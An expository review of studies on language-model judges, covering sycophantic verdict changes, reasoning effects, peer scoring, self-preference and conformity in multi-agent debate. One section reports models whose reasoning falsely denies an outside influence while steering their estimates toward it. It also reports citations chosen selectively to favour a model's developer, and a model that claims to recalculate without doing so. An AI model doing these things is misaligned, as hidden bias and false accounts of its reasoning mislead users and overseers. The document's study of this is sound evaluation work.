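Two judges can change the same number of verdicts after an objection, one because it checks its work and finds a mistake, the other because it simply agrees. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) separated these cases for eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's challenge, keeping everything else identical, including the request to answer again. FlipFlop lacked this re-asking control, and so does *Jagged Judges*, whose repetitions each start a new conversation.

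Six of the models answered arithmetic questions that required following a short program through many rounds. After a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Without a challenge, only 15% of its replies showed a new calculation. Under four of the six politely worded challenges, 70% to 91% did, and about nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer.

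By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When it replied to the same confident opinion without showing a calculation, it changed its answer 98% of the time. In one conversation, it traced all 54 rounds of the program and answered the question correctly. After the challenge, it wrote that it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value.

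Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the most easily swayed judges in the Meta study, where it kept only 51% of its verdicts. The two results are compatible because a model can redo arithmetic but has no comparable procedure for deciding whether a borderline reply is safe. When it rereads the same text, the objection may be the only new information it has.

A model's susceptibility depends on the kind of challenge, even within a single kind of task. On 240 short moral scenarios, Huang and Zhang found almost no rank correlation (−0.01) between how far a user's contrary opinion moved each model and how far a challenge without a stated opinion did. GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts rose by 38.1 points after a fairly confident opinion and by 4.7 after a mild challenge. For Haiku 4.5, the mild challenge had the larger effect (21.7 points against 13.1). Testing a judge with "Are you sure?" may therefore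 reveal little about how it will respond to a user who asserts the opposite verdict.

### Disagreement among judges as a warning

A developer can't put every verdict through ten turns of argument, so it would help to know in advance which ones are likely to change. *Jagged Judges* compares three ways of predicting this: the size of the majority among the nine judges, how consistently a judge repeats its verdict, and whether the verdict stays the same when the order of two arguments is reversed.

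Agreement among the judges best predicted how often verdicts changed. Its average correlation with the rate of change was 0.59 in magnitude, compared with 0.42 for repetition and 0.37 for order. In all 84 combinations of task and challenge, verdicts changed more often when the majority was smaller. The relationship was moderately strong in most combinations, but almost absent for adaptive persuasion on the five-point hedging task (−0.01).

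Disagreement probably identifies items that are hard to classify. Human annotators' disagreements also suggest this. On WildGuard, claimed consensus changed 37.0% of two-option verdicts on items where the annotators had split, and 26.6% where they had been unanimous. The rate is still high for the unanimous items, so ambiguity can't be the only reason verdicts changed.

The comparison may understate how much repetition can detect, because the researchers set randomness to zero where the model allowed it, which makes most repeated verdicts identical. Huang and Zhang sampled each moral scenario 21 times at the normal randomness setting. A contrary opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on scenarios where a model's own answers were fairly evenly split than on those where all 21 agreed. Repetition at normal randomness could therefore give a developer with only one judge a useful warning,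 but it would miss much of the effect. In the three models that the contrary opinion moved most, about half of the total effect came from scenarios where all 21 answers had agreed. In one of these, about pouring water on an open wound to clean it, Claude Sonnet 5 answered "acceptable" 21 times and then switched to "wrong" after a single contrary opinion.

Disagreement is also evidence about accuracy. If nine judges split five to four on a two-option item with one right answer, at least four of them are wrong, which is a good reason to send the item to a person. But if all nine agree, they may still all be wrong, and *Jagged Judges* tests only whether agreement predicts which verdicts will change.

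*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes lenient judges that almost always approved an output, even when it was wrong. A majority vote helped only slightly, since most of the judges made the same mistake. Treating an output as suspect if even a few judges flagged it worked much better. A developer can apply this rule without challenging the judges, but it will still miss an error that every judge approves.

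## Reviewing another model's answer and reasoning

A model judge can make mistakes even when nobody argues with it. Developers commonly try to reduce these mistakes by letting the judge think before its verdict or by showing it the reasoning behind the answer it is grading. Both methods give the judge more text to draw on, but in the second, that text comes from the model under review, whose reasoning may have led it to a wrong answer.

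### Thinking before the verdict

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges. The models have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and can either think at length or answer at once. Each model saw a user's request with two replies and chose the better one. The pairs came from RewardBench, a benchmark that records which reply is better, and each pair appeared in both orders, so guessing would score 50%.

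The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for the largest model. The last column gives computation as a multiple of that in the first row.

| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Written rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
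| Another model's answer for reference | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Thinking helped less than the rubric only on safety, where the rubric raised accuracy by 11 points and thinking raised it by 3.5. The rubric described what a proper refusal looks like and when refusing is a mistake. Thinking can help a model work out whether a solution is valid, but not which policy a developer wants to enforce. The main results don't include a judge that both thinks and uses the rubric, which might do better than either method alone.

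Jayarao and colleagues also report how often only one of the two modes was right, which gives the correction and corruption rates. On hard chat pairs, thinking corrected 57% of the wrong verdicts and made 7% of the right ones wrong. On reasoning pairs, it corrected 90% and made 2% wrong. The ratios of correction to corruption are about 9 and 43, far above the 1.5 and 4.4 at which accuracy would stay the same.

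Even with thinking, the smallest model stayed below 50% on hard chat pairs (46.6%) and safety pairs (48.1%). The study describes this as worse than guessing, but 7.0% and 4.3% of the model's replies, respectively, contained no verdict in the required format. If those replies were counted as wrong, about 50% of the model's readable verdicts were correct, the same as guessing would give.

To test for bias, the researchers changed details that shouldn't affect the verdict. They swapped the order of the replies, claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them, named its author, mentioned the author's gender or race, added an irrelevant story, or made the worse reply longer. The 4-billion-parameter judge was consistent about 91% of the time with thinking and 85% without. Part of this gain comes from higher accuracy, since two correct verdicts on the same pair must agree. The study also has no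 baseline for how often verdicts change when the request stays the same. The reasoning judges in *Jagged Judges* were less consistent than the others under such changes, but most of its items were borderline. Many RewardBench pairs, by contrast, have a clearly better reply that thinking can help find.

Thinking also helped in languages other than English. On a sample of a 23-language benchmark, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 75.57 to 84.45. The average rose in every language, by 4.8 points in simplified Chinese and 13.1 in Persian. Almost none of the gain came from ordinary chat, where the model already got 94% right.

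### Reading the author's reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten language models judge whether answers were right or wrong. Each judge did this once with only the question and answer, and once with the answering model's reasoning as well. Three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 500 questions from each of four sets, two factual and two mathematical. The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

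The table covers Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions of which it got 23.2% right. Tu and colleagues report each kind of error as a share of all answers. The table converts errors on wrong answers to a share of the wrong answers, and errors on right answers to a share of the right answers. It adds the AUROC of the verdicts. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted. Each cell gives the result without the reasoning, then with it.

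| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% → 92% | 10% → 3% | 0.56 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 0.67 → 0.55 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 0.79 → 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 0.81 → 0.74 |

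The first three judges, which the study classes as weak, accepted many more wrong answers when shown the reasoning. When asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video was, Qwen3-8B gave the wrong name and supported it with an invented story about a fan of the band. The story is consistent, so a judge that can't answer the question itself has little reason to reject the answer.

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges use the reasoning more selectively. When these judges saw the reasoning, they accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the answer key rose from 75.8% to 84.0% only because most of the answers it judged were wrong. If its error rates stayed the same, seeing the reasoning would lower its agreement on any set where more than about 38% of the answers were right. Of the three strong judges, only DeepSeek became better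 at telling right answers from wrong ones, and even its rejection rate for right answers on HotpotQA rose from 38% to 68%.

On an easy test, seeing the reasoning can make weak judges look better. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems correctly. When it judged its own answers, seeing the reasoning raised its agreement with the answer key from 75.2% to 94.6%. It reached that score by accepting 99% of the answers, and accepting every answer would have scored 94.0%.

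The researchers then left the answers unchanged but added four true, irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to the beginning or end of the reasoning. In this test, 44.8% of the answers were right. Adding the statements at the beginning reduced the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted from 48.6% to 18.4%, and the share that DeepSeek accepted from 24.4% to 1.0%. With the statements at the end, GPT-4o still accepted 39.2%. When all four statements were false, some judges accepted even fewer answers, but Llama 3.1 8B accepted at least 92% whatever the researchers inserted.

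The answers were the same as before these drops, and DeepSeek must have rejected nearly all of the correct ones. Tu and colleagues take the drops as a sign that judges can notice sufficiently obvious faults in reasoning, but the judges were grading the quality of the text when their task was to grade the answer.

All the judges also accepted more wrong answers after reading DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning, which Tu and colleagues attribute to how polished that reasoning was. Since none of the judges could think before judging, the study can't show whether a judge that works out its own answer first would be harder to mislead.

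### Models that score one another

Some developers have several models solve a problem separately, then score one another's solutions by reading the reasoning. The system returns the solution with the highest score, and the models don't revise their answers after seeing the others. Unlike a majority vote, this method can select a right answer that only one model found.

*Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (Zhan, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested peer review on medical questions with five open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, then scored every solution from 0 to 5, including its own, without knowing which model had written it. Scores of 3 or more were for correct answers, and scores of 4 and 5 also required sound reasoning. The solution with the highest combined score supplied the final answer.

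The researchers ran all 26 possible groups of two to five models. The best group averaged 82.0% across three tests, compared with 77.7% for the best single model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, and 78.9% for the best majority vote. Picking the best of 26 groups on the test questions themselves makes the method look a little better than it is. The group of all five models avoids this problem, and it still did well:

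| Percentage right | HeadQA | MedQA | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B alone | 83.6 | 79.0 | 70.6 | 77.7 |
| Best single model on each test | 83.6 | 79.0 | 75.4 | 79.3 |
| Majority vote, all five | 81.1 | 71.9 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Peer scoring, all five | 85.2 | 81.7 | 77.4 | 81.4 |

The vote is a weak baseline because it gives GPT-oss the same weight as DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which got only 44% right. A developer could also use a small sample of questions with known answers to find the best model for each kind of test. Peer scoring beats choosing models this way by 2.1 points on average, and on HeadQA the difference is only four questions out of 244.

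Zhan and colleagues report that peer scoring consistently beat single models, but this depended on having GPT-oss in the group. All 15 groups with GPT-oss scored higher than GPT-oss alone. The paper gives results for four of the 11 groups without it, and all four scored below their best member, Phi-4. One of these groups, made up of Phi-4, DeepSeek and Qwen2.5, averaged 72.8%, compared with 76.2% for Phi-4 alone, so weak reviewers can overrule a strong author.

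The average scores ranked the five models roughly by accuracy (a correlation of 0.91), but they were far too high. DeepSeek's solutions averaged 3.2, which indicates a correct answer under the rubric, although more than half of them were wrong. About 15% of questions ended in a tie, which the program settled by taking whichever solution came first.

Peer scoring also takes many more model calls than a vote. With *N* models, it needs *N* solutions and *N*² reviews, so five models make 30 calls instead of five. Zhan and colleagues didn't test other uses of 30 calls, such as a vote over many answers from GPT-oss.

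### A more careful way to score

Scoring one solution at a time is a poor way to rank several. A judge may give nearly everything its usual mark, so that the scores hardly separate good solutions from bad ones. Putting solutions side by side helps, but judges then tend to favour whichever comes first or last. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, designed a method called LLM-PeerReview to deal with both problems. With four models, it works like this:

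1. Each model answers the question, and the program arranges the four replies, A, B, C and D, in random order around a ring.
2. Each model then acts as a judge and scores the replies in threes: DAB, ABC, BCD and CDA.
3. The judge scores each group again in reverse order. Every reply is in three of the groups, so it gets six scores from each judge, which the program averages.
4. The program averages the results over the four judges and returns the reply with the highest score.

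In a test with 200 questions from each of four datasets, this raised average accuracy to 66.8%, from 59.7% when judges scored one reply at a time. It also took about four times as much computing time per judge.

A second version gives some judges more influence than others. For each judge, it estimates the probability π*ₘₙ* that the judge gives score *n* to a reply whose true score is *m*. Nobody knows the true scores, so the program starts with a guess, estimates each judge's habits from it, uses those habits to improve the guess, and repeats. The final score of a reply is then

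score = Σ *k* × (probability that the true score is *k*)

A judge that gives every reply a 5 has almost no influence because its scores don't distinguish between replies. But the program has no answer key, so it estimates each judge's reliability from how the judges' scores relate to one another. If most judges make the same mistake, the program will treat them as reliable and a judge that avoided the mistake as unreliable.

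On the full datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics and following instructions, simple averaging scored 67.4% and the weighted version 67.8%. The best single model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 62.7%. Most of that gain comes from choosing the right model for the task. Llama 3.1 was best at trivia and Qwen2.5 at everything else, and using each where it was best would have scored 65.9%. Peer scoring adds only 1.5 to 1.9 points to that, though it can be used without knowing in advance which model is best at each task.

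Mistral-7B's results suggest that judging can be much easier than solving. It solved 26.5% of the problems in MATH, the harder mathematics set. As the only judge, it picked a reply with the right answer 66.4% of the time, compared with 52.2% for a random choice. It may have recognised good solutions, but it was given three replies at once and could have favoured answers that agreed, in which case its scores would partly reflect a vote among the replies.

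### Preference for a model's own work

A model may favour its own solution when scoring it. Zhan and colleagues checked for this by leaving out each model's review of its own solution. Accuracy fell slightly in 13 of the 15 groups they list and barely rose in the other two. With all five models, it fell from 81.4% to 81.0%.

This doesn't prove that the models were impartial. Leaving out self-reviews also removes the strongest model's reviews of its own solutions, which are the solutions most likely to be right. If GPT-oss favours its own solutions, that bias may well make the group more accurate. To measure self-preference, researchers would have to compare the scores a model gives its own solutions with the scores it gives equally good solutions by other models.

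Tu and colleagues found little sign of it in a more direct test. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when asked immediately after writing them, and 61.7% when it judged the same model's answers and reasoning as an outside reviewer. It accepted 53.7% when it saw only the answers. Seeing the reasoning raised the acceptance rate, apparently regardless of whether the model knew the reasoning was its own.

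However, the name attached to an answer can itself affect how a model judges it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents a spreadsheet with four answers to each question and asked them to pick the best. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had written every answer, but the spreadsheet attributed them at random to two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. An unbiased grader would choose each name 25% of the time.

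Both agents favoured the names of more capable models and, to some extent, those of their own company's models. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code picked "claude-opus-3" 37% of the time and "gpt-4o" 26%. OpenAI's Codex leaned towards "gpt-4o" on general questions but showed no preference between the two names on proofs. Betley and colleagues considered whether the agents simply rated their own company's model as more capable, but the agents' explicit ratings didn't match their choices.

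In 250 runs per agent on each of the two sets, the agents never mentioned using the names in their messages to the user. Telling the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. It is safer for a developer to delete the names before the grader sees the file.

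Thinking may not be enough to stop a judge from being swayed by who it is told wrote a reply. In Jayarao and colleagues' bias tests, thinking helped least when a reply's author was named as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert. On hard chat pairs, the judge was slightly less consistent with thinking (83.7%) than without it (85.7%).

### Reasoning that omits its real basis

Reviewers of written reasoning assume that it shows how the model reached its answer. Betley and colleagues found cases where it doesn't. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user had a bet with a friend. An estimate above a certain threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and one below it to a bad cause. In other runs, they swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model would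 land on the good side half the time:

bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, which means 90% of their estimates triggered the good donation. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the leading models, at 0.16.

In one run, a bet would benefit a good cause if Opus 4.6 estimated fewer than 40 million giraffe spots. In the summary of its reasoning, the model first calls the bet an attempt to manipulate its answer and resolves to ignore it. It then keeps lowering its figure for the number of spots per giraffe, which reduces the estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly insisting that it is being honest. Each of those figures is plausible, so a reviewer who checked the steps one by one would find little to reject. Qwen3.6 and Gemini, by contrast, often disclosed the influence,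 writing that they were aiming for the side of the threshold that helped the good cause.

A single run can't prove that a denial is false, because an unbiased model would also land on the good side half the time. Betley and colleagues therefore work from the totals. Suppose that 90 of 100 estimates land on the good side. The bet then influenced about 80 of the 100, since the other 20 would split evenly. If 30 of the 90 traces admit a bias, mention that one is possible or say nothing about it, then at least 50 of the influenced traces must contain a false denial. By this method, a large share of the Claude models' influenced estimates came with false denials. Most of these results come from summaries of the reasoning, but Opus 4.8's full traces acknowledged the influence even less often.

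Selective evidence is even harder for a reviewer to catch. In another test, a user with an interesting job was considering a better-paid but duller one, and asked for research on whether interesting work matters most. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape a dull job in 50% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The paper is real and relevant in both cases, so a reviewer who checked the citations in one reply would find nothing wrong. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its replies about an offer from Anthropic, but most of the other models almost never did.

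The bias is visible only when someone changes the detail that shouldn't matter and compares many replies, but a reviewer normally sees just one. Having the reviewer estimate the number of spots itself, without seeing the bet, would be a better check than having it read the reasoning.

### Reviews that look thorough

Reviews can also be more impressive than useful. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate 3,563 reviews of machine-learning papers, most written by people and 101 by an AI system called the Stanford agentic reviewer. Sonnet scored each review on nine qualities, such as whether it cited specific evidence and made refutable claims, and rated its overall reasoning from 1 to 5.

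The AI reviews averaged 3.50 and recent human reviews averaged 2.86. But the AI reviews were longer, and after adjusting for length and conference, the gap shrank from 0.65 to 0.17. The AI reviews also came from a public showcase, which may display the best examples, and covered different papers from the human reviews.

More importantly, Sonnet scored the reviews without access to the papers, so it could check whether a review pointed to an equation, but not whether the equation was wrong. The nine scores also mostly rose and fell together, with a single factor explaining 65% of their variation. Sonnet seems to have measured only how analytical a review sounds, which is the quality a language model can most easily imitate.

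Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers at a conference, offer a better standard because they had read the papers. They had criticised 37 of the reviewers in their comments. Sonnet's average score for these reviewers was no different from its average for 109 others who had reviewed the same papers, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Scores of this kind also depend heavily on the model that gives them. The researchers had judges sort reviews into four types, from impressionistic to analytical, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed well (0.77), but Sonnet 3.7 and the newer Sonnet 4.6 hardly agreed (0.14) and gave the same label to only a third of the reviews. The older model's consistency therefore doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.6, which produced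 the main ratings, was measuring the right thing.

To separate substance from style, the researchers had Sonnet 3.7 write two reviews of each of 35 papers, similar in length and amount of specific detail. One focused on a central weakness that someone could check, and the other on minor requests. The review with the central weakness scored higher for 33 of the 35 papers, so the scores respond to what a review is about. But the same family of models wrote and rated the reviews, and nobody confirmed that the weaknesses were real. Chen, Wang and colleagues propose repeating the test with errors later identified in published corrections, so that a reviewer can't succeed just by sounding as if it has found something.

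## Showing a model its peers' answers

Peer scoring leaves each model's answer as it was. In multi-agent debate, the models revise their answers after reading one another's. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Several models, often copies of the same one, answer a question separately.
2. Each model receives the others' answers, usually with their reasoning.
3. Each model answers again. Steps 2 and 3 may repeat for several rounds.
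4. A program returns the most common final answer.

Debate therefore combines a majority vote, a second attempt and an exchange of views. A developer can use the first two alone with less computation, so debate is worth the extra computation only if the exchange improves the answers further.

### How much of the gain comes from the vote

Du, Li and colleagues introduced the method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), using three copies of ChatGPT. In one of their problems, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of 595 gems. One copy answered 225 and another 595. After reading the other's solution, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

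Debate raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67.0% for a single answer to 81.8%, and on school mathematics from 77.0% to 85.0%. A vote over three answers without debate scored 69.0% and 81.0%. Du and colleagues noticed that the models were rather "agreeable", and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

Huang and colleagues repeated Du and colleagues' school mathematics test on all 1,319 problems instead of 100. Two rounds of debate among three copies of a model scored 83.0% and used nine answers in all. A vote over three answers scored 82.5%, but a vote over nine scored 88.2%.

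In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from the effect of debate by counting the votes of five copies of a model before any of them had read the others' answers. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests, and its last column gives the result for the best of nine versions of debate.

| Model | Single answer | Vote before debate | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
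| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.9 |

Debate hurt Qwen less than the averages suggest. Nearly all of its loss came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate 76%. On the other six tests, both scored about 73%. For Llama, the vote was still about 2 points ahead when arithmetic was excluded.

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a mathematical model that works like an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each possible answer. A copy answers by drawing a ball, then adds a ball for each answer it reads, in that answer's colour. Suppose the urn holds *A* balls, a share *p* of them in the right colour, and the copy reads *n* answers that are each right with probability *p*. The expected share of the right colour is then

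(*pA* + *pn*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*

Some debates move towards the truth and others away from it, but the average stays the same, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale. This result depends on the assumption that copies give right and wrong answers equal weight. It shows what happens if models can't tell a good argument from a bad one, but not whether they can.

When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop any copy from giving up a right answer, Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6%. Without the key, they had copies keep or adopt the majority's answer. This did better than ordinary debate but reached only 76.3%, slightly below majority voting.

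Newer studies mostly agree. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 open models on 100 questions from each of several sets. Three copies of a model debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points wherever there was room for improvement. A vote over nine separate answers did as well as debate on mathematics and exam questions, and 2.3 points better on questions about everyday life. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens, mainly because each copy had to read the others' replies.

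Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that can make debate look worse than it is. The replies that the copies had to read were sometimes too long for the model to take in, and the software cut them off without warning. Debate scored 1.8 points below voting before this was fixed and tied with it afterwards. Earlier experiments may have had the same problem.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) collected 474 published comparisons between communicating models and either repeated sampling or a baseline with a matched budget. The communicating models scored 4.2 points lower on average and did better in about a quarter of the comparisons. That average doesn't represent the whole field, since most of the studies were designed to check earlier claims about debate. Another study, which compared methods with roughly similar budgets, found a gain of 2.0 points from communication.

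Copies of one model probably gain little from seeing each other's answers, because they are all given the same question and none has evidence that the others lack. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, exchanging answers could help more when the models have different evidence, when an outside tool can check their answers, or when they tend to make different mistakes.

Debate can fail even when models have different evidence. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated four-option questions. Each copy saw some private clues and some shared ones, and the shared clues pointed to a wrong option. Debate scored 18.2%, worse than guessing, while a single copy that saw all the clues scored 92.5%. The copies mentioned all of their private clues on only 6% of the questions.

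### Reconsidering alone and with peers

*Not All Flips Are Conformity*, by Hao and colleagues, measures how the exchange in a debate changes each answer, which comparing the debate with a vote doesn't show. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Second answers were available for 1,040 of these, so the study could track 5,200 individual answers.

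The table compares the copies' first answers with their answers after reconsidering alone or with peers.

| | Changed their answer (%) | Individual answers right, disputed questions (%) | Majority right, all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | 36.9 | 76.22 |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0 | 42.2 | 77.35 |
| With peers' answers | 46.9 | 44.5 | 77.18 |
| With peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6 | 45.9 | 77.35 |

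When copies reconsidered alone, 3,277 answers stayed the same. Of these, 960 (29.3%) changed to a peer's answer when the copy saw its peers' answers. Among those changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Another 487 answers stayed the same when the model saw its peers' answers but changed when it saw their reasoning. These changes introduced slightly more mistakes (166) than they corrected (146).

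When the copies reconsidered alone, they corrected 727 of 3,282 wrong answers (22%) and gave up 452 of 1,918 right ones (24%). Individual accuracy rose by 5.3 points only because nearly two-thirds of the first answers to these questions were wrong. The gain therefore doesn't show that the copies could recognise their mistakes.

### Why better individual answers didn't improve the vote

On the disputed questions, the copies gave about 190 more right answers after reading their peers' reasoning than after reconsidering alone. The majority answer became right on 107 questions and wrong on another 107, so the total number of right majority answers did not change. When the copies had reconsidered their first answers alone, the majority answer had become right on 130 questions and wrong on 75.

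A vote depends only on which answer has the most support, so extra right answers are wasted where the right answer was already ahead. Here is an invented example with three questions and five copies, in which all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer:

| | Right copies after reconsidering alone | Right copies after reading peers |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Question 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Question 3 | 2 | 3 |
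| Right answers in total | 8 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Questions with a right majority | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Individual accuracy can rise even if the exchange never changes the majority answer. If five copies independently answer a two-option question and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 68% of the time. If the minority then always joins the majority, each copy is also right 68% of the time, but the accuracy of the vote doesn't change. Higher individual accuracy is therefore weak evidence that debate helps, unless the user plans to read only one copy's answer.

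The 95% confidence interval for the difference in vote accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points, or about 29 questions either way, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the exchange. But the exchange used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone, and any gain would have to be large enough to justify them.

### How many of the peers are right

A copy can learn the right answer from its peers only if one of them has it. Of the 1,811 wrong answers that copies kept after reconsidering alone, 49% were on questions that none of the other four copies got right, and only 11% were on questions that a majority of the others got right. Groups of identical models are prone to this because a question that misleads one copy will often mislead the rest.

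Hao and colleagues then controlled how many peers were correct. They took 250 questions on which a copy of the model had given a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone. For each question, they used the answer key to make up the four peers' answers.

| Peers with the right answer | Copy's accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6 |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0 |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2 |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2 |

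When three peers agreed on a wrong answer, having the fourth give the right one raised GPT-4o's score by 8.4 points. Having a second peer give the right answer raised it by another 47.2. GPT-4o seems to have responded much more to the number of peers behind an answer than to the answer itself, which is a problem for any debate that relies on one correct copy of a model to persuade the others.

The copies did have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Hao and colleagues compared cases in which the same number of peers supported the copy's first answer. When at least one peer was right, a wrong copy switched to the right answer 33.1% of the time, while a right copy switched to a peer's wrong answer 24.4% of the time. Adding the peers' reasoning raised these rates to 40.4% and 32.1%. The gap stayed between 8 and 9 points, so the reasoning made the copies more likely to switch in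 either direction but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Another experiment shows how persuasive a bad argument can be. A single peer gave a wrong answer in one of four ways: alone, with a claim that it was correct, with generic text that didn't address the question, or with a plausible but false argument. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer in 500 cases.

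| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o's figures are not fairly comparable with the others because Hao and colleagues picked questions on which GPT-4o had already switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The prompt also presented the right answer as the model's earlier one, but in 193 of the 500 cases GPT-4o had actually given the wrong answer that the peer now proposed. Comparing figures within each column is more informative, and the specific false argument was the most effective for all three models.

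A model may also choose its new answer before it writes any reasons. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made three small open models answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. In 49% to 65% of the cases where a model eventually changed its answer, it already gave the new answer at this point. When the models reconsidered without peers, the figure was 13% to 35%. A model's explanation for changing its answer in a debate is therefore poor evidence of what caused the change.

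### Telling copies to resist their peers

If copies follow their peers too readily, an obvious remedy is to tell them not to. Hao and colleagues added an instruction to re-examine the question independently and to change an answer only for a concrete reason. They used it for the 20% of answers that a statistical model rated most likely to change.

The instruction reduced changes of every kind. New mistakes fell by 1.4 points and corrections by 2.1, while switches from one wrong answer to another fell by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

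It is hard to tell which changes to prevent. The statistical model predicted fairly well which copies would adopt a peer's answer (AUROC 0.80), but it was much worse at predicting which would switch from a right answer to a wrong one (0.66). When Hao and colleagues used the answer key to select only copies whose first answer was right, the same instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points in the group most at risk. Those copies had no mistakes to correct, so making them less likely to change their answers could hardly do harm.

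### How often models change their answers when asked again

The 37% rate for reconsidering alone applies to questions on which the copies had already disagreed. The rate was much lower when Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its earlier answers to all 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, three per question, and it depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider".

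Answers to three fresh requests that showed no earlier answer differed more often than either. On average, 22.4% of pairs of answers to the same question differed, even though the researchers set randomness to zero. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model tends to keep an answer it can see.

How often models change their answers also varies greatly between models. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, compared with 37.0% for GPT-4o and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers, 47.8%, when it saw its peers' answers. Without the reconsidering-alone rate for comparison, that figure would look like strong evidence of conformity.

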